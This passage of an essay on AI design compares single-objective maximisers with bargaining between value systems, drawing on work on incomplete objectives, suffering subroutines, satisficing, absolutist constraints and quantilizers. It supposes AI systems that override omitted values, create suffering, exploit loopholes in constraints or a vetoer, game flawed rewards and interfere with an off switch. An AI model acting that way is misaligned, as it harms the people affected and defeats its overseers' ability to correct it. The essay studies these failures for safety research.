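# Maximising one objective or bargaining between value systems in the design of AI

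## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that acts in the world needs a way to rank the outcomes it could bring about, and people disagree about the ranking. Suppose a group is about to build a system so capable that its decisions will shape much of what happens afterwards. Some of the designers want it to produce as much happiness as possible. Others want it to prevent suffering first, and to promote happiness only once the worst suffering has been prevented. The rest want it to keep forests, reefs, languages and temples roughly as they are.

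The designers could pick one of these aims and have the system maximise it, or they could give the system a rule based on a compromise among all of them. Maximising one aim is simpler, but the system then gives no weight to anything that aim leaves out. A shared rule spreads influence more widely, but somebody still has to decide who takes part and on what terms, and negotiations sometimes go badly.

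Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute draws nearly the same distinction in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He separates "predetermined" ethical views, which designers fix before the system has observed what anybody thinks, from "social choice" designs, which derive the system's ethics from the views of many people. His examples of predetermined views are maximising the welfare of all sentient beings and maximising the fitness of ecosystems. Machines built on these two views would treat a rainforest, with its parasites and predators, very differently.

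### Objectives, value systems and standing

A value system is a set of views about which outcomes are better or worse. A person, a group or an AI can hold one. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main concern is reducing suffering, pictures a value system as a list of weights, one for each thing that somebody might value. His example has four such things: happiness, knowledge, complexity and the number of paperclips. A hedonistic utilitarian, who values only happiness, has the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0. Someone who also values knowledge and complexity might have 0.94, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.

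Suppose a change adds two units of happiness, destroys one unit of knowledge, and adds one unit of complexity and four paperclips. Multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 2 for the utilitarian and 1.97 for the other person. The scores are close only by chance. If the change destroyed ten units of knowledge, the utilitarian's score would still be 2, but the other person's would fall to 0.26. Tomasik concedes that this picture is too simple for value systems that are not sums of separate parts, but it shows that someone who gives a thing zero weight is indifferent to how much of it is gained or lost.

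An objective is a similar function that scores outcomes for an AI system, which then acts to raise the score. If the objective is total happiness alone, suffering has no weight. If it is happiness minus suffering, suffering counts, but the system would accept any amount of it in exchange for enough extra happiness. The happiness faction could therefore build more than one kind of system, and the designers who put preventing suffering first have reason to worry about each.

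An objective is monotone if its score always rises with more of the counted quantity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the usual example, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) whose programmers have told it to produce as many paperclips as possible. Even after a trillion paperclips, one more improves the score. The paper contrasts this with the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who in 1972 described achieving a goal as keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits. In a living body, for example, temperature and blood sugar each have a healthy range.

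Ashby's description differs from the paperclip objective in having many variables and in treating some level as enough. An objective can have one of these features without the other. One that adds up ten quantities without limit has many variables, but more of each is always better. A thermostat tracks only one variable, but stops heating once the room is warm enough. The aims in the opening case also differ in whether they can be fully met. Happiness has no obvious ceiling. Suffering has a floor at zero, though a system could keep using resources indefinitely to lower the chance that any remains. Preserving a given reef or language looks more like something one can finish, or at least keep up with modest resources.

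The designers who want suffering prevented first hold a downside-focused view, a value system that in practice puts preventing very bad outcomes, above all suffering, before creating good ones. Some people hold such views because they think that only suffering matters morally. Others think that happiness matters too, but that extreme suffering heavily outweighs it or that bringing new happy people into existence is not especially important. Expectations about the future can also lead to the same priorities. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will share them if they expect a future with far more suffering to prevent than happiness to create. The disagreement with the happiness faction is sharpest over mixed futures, such as a civilisation spread across thousands of planets in which nearly everyone flourishes and a small fraction live in agony. The happiness faction may well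 call that future a triumph, while a strongly downside-focused person may consider it a catastrophe because the small fraction in agony could be billions of people.

A design can take account of people who disagree with its main aim in two ways. The first is a cooperation term, which is a part of an objective or decision rule that gives weight to the goals of other value systems. For example, the designers of a happiness maximiser might add a term that raises its score when forests survive, because preservationists want them to survive. The second is standing, which is a stronger notion. A value system has standing if the decision rule responds to it even when its holders cannot enforce it. A cooperation term does not always confer standing, because its weights may depend on economic or military power, in which case a group that loses its power also loses its weight.

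In Baum's usage, individuals have "standing" if their ethical views go into a design. His example is a self-driving car. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. Driving fast suits them, but the extra energy use and pollution harm almost everyone outside the car. Baum cites a study that found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how engineers program the vehicle, which adds up to an enormous amount of energy over a worldwide fleet. People outside the car can do little about any single journey, so their interests count only if the designers include them in the rule that governs how the car drives.

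### What a bargain consists of

A bargaining situation consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains all the outcomes the parties could bring about if they agreed to, and the disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't agree.

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to greatly reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the whole future. Each side scores its own victory at 100 and its defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning. The disagreement point, which is what each side can expect on average if it refuses to deal, is therefore 50, although the race itself can only end in 100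 or 0 for each side.

The feasible outcomes include compromises as well as total victory for one side. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least (such as many insects), keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity, and supply robot animals or simulations without the suffering. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average. The extra 10 is its gain from trade, which is what it gets from the agreement beyond what it could expect without one. The figures are made up. A deal is possible because the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of termites. If the two sides wanted exact opposites for every animal, any improvement for one would be an equal loss for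 the other.

Changing the odds of the race moves the disagreement point but not the feasible outcomes. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they can expect 80 without a deal, so they would turn down the 60–60 arrangement they would have welcomed at even odds. Tomasik acknowledges that compromises will give more to those with more power, even though many people's intuitions about fairness and democracy call for an equal say.

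The parties need a disagreement point because looking only for an outcome that wastes nothing is too weak a test. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that a machine that maximises one owner's utility and disregards the other's is Pareto optimal, because any change in the neglected owner's favour would take something from the favoured one. Critch remarks that two nations would clearly not agree to build such a machine. The neglected nation could walk away and build its own, so it would reject any deal that left it worse off than doing that.

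A designer can use the idea of bargaining without the parties being present. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to work out what idealised bargainers would agree to for their mutual benefit, and to treat the result as the moral answer. The model must include every stakeholder in the imagined negotiation, even those the story describes as absent. This can give standing to people with no power to enforce anything. But the disagreement point then no longer comes from the real world, so somebody has to assume what the absent parties would have had without a deal.

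### Where the question came from

The debate over whose values a superintelligent system should serve is older than the work on bargaining. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers of such a system deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and proposed that it act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought further. He also opposed building in a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he pointed out, and a machine given ten of them would completely disregard the rest. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. On practical grounds, he worried that a design serving only some people's values would give everyone else a motive to fight over it. To guard against this, he asked what advice he would give to programmers whose values he abhorred, if they were about to build a superintelligence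 and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and he concluded that he should follow that advice himself.

Tomasik approached the subject as someone whose values are in the minority. In his 2013 essay, he treats value systems as something like traders in a market, each seeking a share of the future's resources, and argues that people who want to reduce suffering would do better by striking deals than by fighting for total control. His *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends helping other value systems whenever doing so requires little sacrifice. Tomasik recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a related idea in 2008, in which charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate would redirect offsetting parts of their budgets to a cause both approve of. Ord named such arrangements "moral trade" in a paper in the journal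 *Ethics*, and the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, *Research on Moral Trade* (2015), describes them as improving matters from every viewpoint involved.

Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at Berkeley, applied bargaining to the policy of a single shared machine. He considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful system together, and a couple who buy a household robot and give it conflicting commands. If agreeing on the machine's policy is too difficult, the parties will fall back on separate machines. The couple might then have robots that work against each other, and the nations might enter an arms race that leaves each of them less time to make its system safe. His mathematics concerns what a jointly owned machine must do when its owners have different beliefs as well as different wishes.

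More recent work has broadened the question and begun to study it experimentally. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, asks how far groups with very different moral views could get towards a near-best future by trading with one another if they never agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) studies deliberation among several language-model agents as a way to align models with collective values. Its sample instructions deliberately conflict. One calls for a plan that avoids technology and relies on manual work, while another calls for a plan built on cutting-edge automation.

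These projects differ in what they combine. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation. Moral aggregation, which they associate with machine ethics, mainly combines several values and combines uncertain beliefs about the facts. Social aggregation combines different people's values, and work on value alignment tends to rely on it to handle plural values and uncertainty about morality. The two can use the same arithmetic, but only social aggregation can involve parties, such as nations, that are able to leave a negotiation.

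### Three questions that people run together

Whether a maximiser overrides the values its objective leaves out depends on the objective and the ability to pursue it. This question can be answered without deciding whether the overriding would be bad. A designer who believes that only happiness matters could agree that the happiness machine would level the temples and be content with that.

Whether a maximiser would compromise for its own ends depends on its surroundings, above all on who else has power and what they might do with it. If the preservationists control the electricity supply, a happiness maximiser may do well to leave them their forests. Tomasik insists that such a compromise requires no concern for what the other side wants. The same reasoning supports two conditions in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay's advice: helping another value system matters more when that system is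 powerful, and the help should stop if the other side refuses to cooperate.

Whether designers should build the system so that other value systems have standing is a question of ethics and politics, and findings about how maximisers behave will not settle it alone. One argument in favour is that people ought to have a say in decisions that affect them. A serious difficulty, raised by Baum, is that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover, because the result depends on whose views are included, how the designers measure them and how they combine them. Designers who adopt a shared rule to avoid imposing their own ethics will still have to make ethical choices when they write the rule.

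People often carry the answer to one of these questions over to another. Even if a happiness maximiser would override everything else, the designers need not turn to bargaining, because they might instead limit how far the system pursues happiness. And even if the maximiser would strike deals with anyone strong enough to obstruct it, those deals would do little to protect farm animals or people not yet born, who have nothing to threaten or offer. They may also do little to protect the preservationists once the machine has its own power supply.

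A system can also give others standing and still maximise. The designers could score every outcome separately by each of their three aims, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and have the system maximise the total. The system would then have a single objective, which might well be monotone, and every faction would have standing in it, whether or not that faction could enforce anything.

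## Why a single unlimited objective overrides what it leaves out

Suppose a system controls a fixed budget of land, energy and computing power, and its objective counts only one quantity, X, such as happiness or paperclips. More X always raises the score. Any resources used for something else could have produced X, so the system treats that use as a loss unless it leads to more X later. The objective gives no weight to temples, for example, so the system will demolish one if the cleared site yields even a billionth of a unit more X, however many people love the temple.

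A system that maximises X without limit can override the value of temples even if it isn't hostile to them and X isn't a bad thing to want. Adding more things to the objective doesn't help much, because anything still left out has zero weight.

Some omitted things would survive, at least for a while. The system would keep a power station because it needs electricity, and it might leave a temple on a remote mountain alone because demolishing it would mean giving up more X than the site could yield. But it would scrap the power station once it had a better one, and it would demolish the temple once more efficient machinery made doing so a net gain in X.

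### The painful algorithm

The worst a system can do to temples is destroy the ones that exist. With suffering it can do more harm, because it can create suffering that would not otherwise have occurred.

Suppose a system that maximises only X has 100 units of computing and a choice of two algorithms. The painless one yields 1.0 X per unit of computing. The painful one yields 1.1 X, but also produces one unit of suffering. The system runs the painful algorithm on everything and gets 110 X and 100 units of suffering, when the painless algorithm would have given it 100 X and no suffering. It would make the same choice if the gain in X were 0.1% instead of 10%.

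The obvious fix is to subtract suffering from the score with some weight, w. Each unit of computing then scores 1.1 − w with the painful algorithm and 1.0 with the painless one, so the system still chooses the painful algorithm whenever w is below 0.1. At a weight of 0.05, the totals are 105 and 100, so the system runs the painful algorithm on the whole budget and causes as much suffering as it would with no suffering term. At a weight of 0.2, the totals are 90 and 100, and it switches completely to the painless algorithm. Because the yields are constant, suffering stays the same as w rises towards 0.1, then drops all at once when w passes it.

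A term for suffering therefore protects against it only if its weight is high enough, and how high depends on the available technology. The 0.1 in the example is the extra X gained per unit of suffering. If the painful algorithm yielded 1.5 X per unit, the weight would have to exceed 0.5. Designers who set w at 0.2 after studying the algorithms they know about are protected against those algorithms, but a capable system will look for others. If X is happiness, and the designers can measure it in the same units as suffering, a classical utilitarian (who counts the two equally) would set w at 1. That easily rules out the painful algorithm in the example, but it would permit one that yielded 2.1 X.

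### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, a human's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them, so the world can't have more of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot an objective that counts only J of the L attributes and always rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, and its score approaches the highest achievable value, or grows without limit if there is none.

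If this process settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its minimum. To see why, suppose the robot had settled on a state where some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, so it had not settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone is unsurprising and may not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

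Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any chosen level, however low, whichever attributes its incomplete objective counts. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the set of feasible worlds at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can satisfy the second condition: as an attribute grows, the benefit of each further unit, relative to the resources it uses, approaches zero. (The version they prove also assumes that utility and resource use are sums over separate attributes, and that the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible.) If the compactness condition fails, so does the guarantee, because one can then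 construct an incomplete objective that the robot could pursue to the limit while the human's utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle for an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

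In a made-up example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. A designer who checked at that point would see only improvement. But the system carries on, and if no attribute can go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots show the same early rise and later fall, with utility ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers include in the objective.

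The theorem requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which makes it more worrying for suffering than for temples. The damage to temples stops once they are all gone, but freedom from suffering can keep falling until the available resources can produce no more suffering. In the painful-algorithm example, the limit was 100 units only because the system had 100 units of computing.

The assumption I would expect critics to press hardest is that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others.

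In practice, a single unlimited objective often doesn't override what it leaves out. If users who feel well watch more advertisements, for example, a system can increase revenue by looking after them. Nor is every omission ruinous. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that, for language models trained by reinforcement learning, behaviour that is optimal for a reward with a missing component is strictly worse by the complete reward, but it may be only slightly worse.

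*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximising a stand-in for one's real utility does harm. One of Neth's criticisms is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave attributes out, when an objective might include every attribute in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines that case and finds that including every attribute is not enough to prevent harm. Suppose people value 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b, so both quantities increase with a and b. Given 10 units of resources to divide between a and b, the system puts all 10 into b. People value that result at 10, but they would have valued putting all 10 into a at 20.

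Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant whose AI manager maximises a score based on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some exchange rates between the two, the manager's best plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though higher satisfaction always raises the score. Their theorem concerns outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. It shows that some objective that counts all the right attributes will lead a powerful system to whichever of these outcomes people like least. They add that the theorem proves only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one. How bad the least-liked outcome is depends on which combinations of attributes are possible.

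### Suffering as a by-product

The painful algorithm is a made-up example, and nobody knows whether useful computations would really involve suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give reasons to take the possibility seriously. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and they suggest it may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence might build subordinate agents, such as worker robots or programs that handle parts of a larger task. If the capacity for pain were the most efficient way to make these agents do their jobs, a system that gave suffering no weight would build it in. Sotala and Gloor call the results "suffering subroutines". Empathy restrains humans somewhat, but the pressures that made it evolve might not apply to a system with no equals to get along with.

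These agents might also have little happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and relationships over time. A system that supplied everything its workers needed and aimed to keep control of them might have a use for their fear but little use for their joy.

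They describe several ways this could happen. The system might care only about humans, or an attempt to give it human values might fail and leave it indifferent to suffering. In the case they call "uncooperativeness", the system is a classical utilitarian that cares about suffering but gives no weight to cooperating with other value systems. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, or more than eight billion billion a day. A system that took the figure literally might build its colonisation robots with suffering subroutines if painless designs would take longer to develop, even if it gave suffering quite a high weight.

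Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that much depends on which computations can suffer. If very simple algorithms can, an indifferent system could create enormous amounts of suffering that its objective doesn't measure. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, there might be much less. The inference from evolution is also fairly weak, since evolution could only modify existing animals, and an engineer starting afresh might find something better than pain. Sotala and Gloor mention one such proposal, David Pearce's idea of minds that respond to differences between degrees of bliss and never suffer.

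Efficiency can also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same motive could lead them to stop keeping animals. In the example, if the painful algorithm yielded 0.9 X instead of 1.1, a system with no concern for suffering would choose the painless one. The override argument establishes that efficiency would decide which method the system chooses. Whether efficient methods will tend to be painful is a separate, empirical question, and the record with animals is not encouraging. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose to about 70 billion by 2020. People did this without wanting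 the animals to suffer, which also lends some support to DiGiovanni's view that aligning AI with human intentions would not be enough to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

### A machine that only minimises suffering

A system designed only to minimise suffering, as a downside-focused designer might want, would also be a single-objective maximiser, with a score equal to minus the amount of suffering. Given the 100 units of computing, it would score zero whether it ran the painless algorithm or left the computers off, so it would be indifferent between 100 X and none. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the algorithm caused suffering, it would leave the computers off.

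On a larger scale, the surest way for the machine to keep suffering at zero is to have no creatures that can suffer. If it could end all sentient life painlessly, it would have reason to do so, and then to prevent life from returning. It would override everyone who values life, culture or happiness, for the same reason that a happiness maximiser would override the preservationists.

This machine would horrify many downside-focused people. It comes closest to the views DiGiovanni describes that give intense suffering lexical priority. On those views, an act that avoids a net increase in intense suffering is preferable to one that doesn't, whatever else is at stake. Other people hold only that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral, which does not put reducing suffering ahead of the happiness of people who already exist. Sotala and Gloor observe that someone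 can think never being born is no misfortune and still think it bad to kill people against their wishes. An objective that counts only suffering ignores these distinctions. The happiness faction could fairly make a similar objection to its own machine, since few people who value happiness want every temple demolished.

### The case for a single objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that if an objective completely represents what the designers want, better optimisation surely serves them better. The same can be said of an objective that completely represents what is actually good. If X really is the only thing that matters, running the painless algorithm wastes 10 X out of a possible 110, and reserving a tenth of the budget for temples wastes a tenth of what the system could have achieved. If X is happiness, the waste is good lives that nobody gets to live. If the downside-focused designers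 are right instead, a concession to the happiness faction could mean that people endure agony the system could have prevented. Few people think an ideal law on slavery would give some weight to slaveholders' moral views, and a designer who is sure of the right objective may see a compromise with other value systems in much the same way.

I think this argument is valid as far as it goes, but every faction can make it.

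The happiness faction and the downside-focused designers can each argue that compromise would sacrifice a lot of value if their own view were correct, but this argument doesn't show which view is correct.

The designers would also need to be right about how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, as well as about what matters, and small errors can do serious harm. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI in charge of a railway junction where two trains are approaching. It can let both go straight, turn either one, or turn both and cause a crash. Its values match the humans' for every outcome except the crash, which it rates highest of all, so a powerful maximiser would cause the crash. In a model with continuously varying outcomes, Cross and colleagues prove that however closely the designers require the system's values to match their own, short of a perfect match, some objectives that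 meet the requirement are still this bad. They concede that the objective they construct for the proof is not a natural one, and that most close matches may turn out well.

### Power, accuracy and saturation

How much a maximiser overrides depends heavily on how capable it is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systems that pursue a fixed, outcome-based objective that only approximates what their designers want. They compare two robots. The first runs on a randomly initialised neural network and knows nothing about the world, so it will probably fall over and lie there. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, so it would rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably with catastrophic results.

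Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the performance of these two robots. They give conditions under which virtually any fixed objective of this kind takes a sufficiently capable system below the threshold, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. The danger comes from the system's competence. A coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle to do much damage by acting at random, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes, and they note that most examples of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in an objective) in the earlier literature were benign. Their conclusion assumes that maximising a random objective usually ends far worse than doing nothing,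 which a sceptic could dispute.

Other people's power also matters, because someone who cared about suffering and had enough resources might pay the system to use the painless algorithm.

A system that maximises imperfectly would still do much of the harm. If it could not tell a yield of 1.0 from one of 1.1 and picked an algorithm at random for each unit of computing, it would cause about 50 units of suffering instead of 100. A system that pursued X one day in five and sat idle on the others would still demolish the temples, only more slowly. The argument applies only if the system is pursuing an outcome. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do, and their result covers only objectives that score outcomes. Whether present models behave like maximisers of anything is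 an empirical question.

The remaining condition is that the score never stops rising. Suppose it stops at 90 X. The system can now reach the top score with either algorithm, so the objective no longer favours the painful one, but it doesn't favour the painless one either. However, the painful algorithm needs only about 82 units of computing to produce 90 X, while the painless one needs 90. If the system has any use for the spare computing, such as double-checking that it has produced 90 X, the painful algorithm regains its advantage.

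The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising only some variables will often push the rest to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that this is likely when the system drives the variables it optimises to unusual levels, but argues that it is less obvious when those variables need only take plausible values. But as the post's title indicates, even a system that tries to hold a quantity steady can be dangerous, so a bounded objective needs more than a ceiling on its score to be safe.

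## Limits on maximising that involve no bargaining

A system that maximises X sacrifices temples because it gives them no weight and because more X always raises its score. A designer could keep the weights and change only how strongly the system pursues X. Such a system would not consult or bargain with anyone, but it might spare most of the temples because it would not need the land.

### A ceiling on the score

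The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) models this as a step function that scores an outcome 1 if it exceeds a reference level and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference level is 90 X, and the system can either keep the temples and produce 95 X or demolish them and produce 110 X. Both plans score 1, so any preference for leaving things alone would save the temples. An unlimited maximiser would spare them only if its objective valued them at 15 X or more.

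No system can be certain it has passed 90 X, and trying to make sure can use up a lot of resources. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley reports Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep checking forever in case it had miscounted. Eckersley thinks designers could probably avoid this easily by rounding the estimated probability of success, so that 99.6% counts as 100%, or by subtracting a small amount from the system's score for each further action or unit of resources it uses.

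Those remedies may well stop the endless checking, but they do nothing to prevent suffering. The penalty on resource use makes suffering more likely, because the painful algorithm needs less computing to reach 90 X, and a system penalised for computing will therefore choose it.

The level must also be achievable. If the designers set it at 200 X and the best ordinary plan yields 110, every ordinary plan scores zero, and the system will choose any plan that might reach 200 X, however unlikely. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds a related problem in a simple learning rule that compares each action's results with a target. If the target is too high, the learner never settles on an action. Even with a sensible target, a satisficing system might build an unlimited maximiser to do the work, because that is a very effective way to exceed 90 X. *New paper* (2015), from the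 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this an obvious objection to satisficing.

### Acts the system may never perform

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, proposes forbidding certain acts no matter what they would gain. The system gives each act one score for how badly it violates a duty and another for the value it produces. It chooses the act with the least serious violation and uses value only to break ties. A system with a duty not to cause suffering would reject the painful algorithm even if that algorithm yielded a thousand times as much X.

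Taken literally, the rule would forbid driving to the supermarket, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected violation to the nearest multiple of some number. If that number is 0.1 deaths, a 1% chance of killing one person rounds to zero, and the system may weigh the benefits. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people is an expected ten deaths, so it still counts as a violation.

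Barrington argues for constraints mainly because they guard against mistakes in the objective. Suppose the designers think there is one chance in a million that they would ever want the system to kill millions of people, and one in a thousand that its values have gone wrong in a way that would make it try. If they then learn that it is trying, faulty values are about a thousand times more likely to be the reason, so they lose almost nothing by forbidding the act in advance. Constraints would also stop a system from experimenting with disastrous acts while it learns, and from interfering with its own off switch.

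Such limits might help even when the objective is right. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. A happiness maximiser would replace humanity with these beings. Designers could try to prevent this by teaching it that humans are worth more than any number of them, but a capable learner would either find evidence against this false belief or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide, for example, that human DNA gives humans their value, and fill the world with creatures that have human DNA and no feelings. A constrained system can believe that replacing humanity would be better and still not do it.

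Barrington's theory has an odd consequence when the system is uncertain. In one example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her but save many other people. If not, firing will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If a 1% risk of killing is permissible, he should fire. Yet if he knew where the bullet was, he should not fire, wherever it was. Barrington accepts this and argues that it isn't irrational for an agent who judges acts by more than their outcomes.

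However, it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber, because looking could only stop him from saving people. A system that saw a slight chance that its worker programs could suffer might have the same reason not to investigate.

An agent could also split a forbidden risk into smaller ones, since a hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk of killing would each have that risk rounded to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risk, which would require a system running as thousands of copies to keep a shared record of the risks taken. Constraints can also have loopholes. A system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. One of Barrington's training schemes pairs a maximiser with a "vetoer" that blocks unacceptable risks. He expects the maximiser to learn not to propose acts that the vetoer will block, but it might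 equally learn which harmful acts the vetoer fails to recognise.

Constraints learned in training may not be absolute in practice either. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) says that language models generally protect life in obvious dilemmas. It tests whether they still protect living systems under pressures such as a quota or an instruction to treat one metric as the sole objective.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

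Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take in the situation. It ranks the actions by how well they meet the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

Quantilization is attractive because a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If human engineers would use the painful algorithm once in a thousand times, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will use it at most once in a hundred. The expected harm from relying on this quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, as MIRI reports. The designers don't have to list the harms they are worried about. Temples would get some protection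 even if no designer had thought of them, because engineers seldom demolish temples.

The protection weakens as the system gets more selective. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% could use the painful algorithm every time. The protection also depends on how people behave. If the base distribution comes from livestock farmers, keeping animals in terrible conditions is an ordinary action, and quantilizing does nothing to prevent it.

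Long plans are a further difficulty because the increases in probability multiply. If the system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately at 10%, each action can become up to ten times likelier than it would be among humans, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times likelier. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. Adding randomness without a suitable base distribution does not help much. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a case in which most actions lead to a worthless state that displays a high reward, and agents that sometimes act at random spend nearly all their time there.

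Carey tested quantilizers, trained on human demonstrations, on three tasks with misleading objectives. The first task rewarded a car for being far to the right when the real aim was to get over a hill (901 demonstrations). The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to travel (3,835 demonstrations). In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want (380 demonstrations). The quantilizers achieved the real aim better than a conventional reinforcement learner in all three tasks, because the conventional learner exploited the flawed objective.

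The most selective quantilizer did substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of the humans, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee, which requires a limit on how much better an action can be than the objective indicates, applied only in pinball. Carey proves that without such a limit, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

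### Giving priority to the worst-served objective

If designers know which values they want to protect, they can give the system an objective for each. The simplest way to stop it from sacrificing one of them is a maximin rule, which judges each action by its lowest score on any objective. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas study softer versions that still give some weight to the other objectives. Their most promising rule transforms each score, x, before adding them up. A positive score becomes ln(x + 1), which rises more slowly as x increases, and a negative score becomes 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, which falls faster as x decreases.

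Suppose one plan scores +5 on happiness and −3 on suffering, and another scores +1 and 0. Adding the scores puts the first plan ahead, 2 to 1. Under the soft maximin rule, the first plan gets 1.8 − 19.1 = −17.3 and the second gets 0.7, so the system chooses the second.

Smith and colleagues tried their rules in four small grid worlds. In two of them, an agent delivers bottles and may drop some. Dropped bottles break in one of these worlds, but the agent can pick them up in the other. In the third, it has to push a box aside without jamming it into a corner, and in the fourth it should close doors behind it. The agent received one reward for performance and another, called alignment, for avoiding side effects. The researchers ran each task with the original rewards and with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They compared their rules with an existing threshold rule,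 which secures a set level of alignment and then maximises performance.

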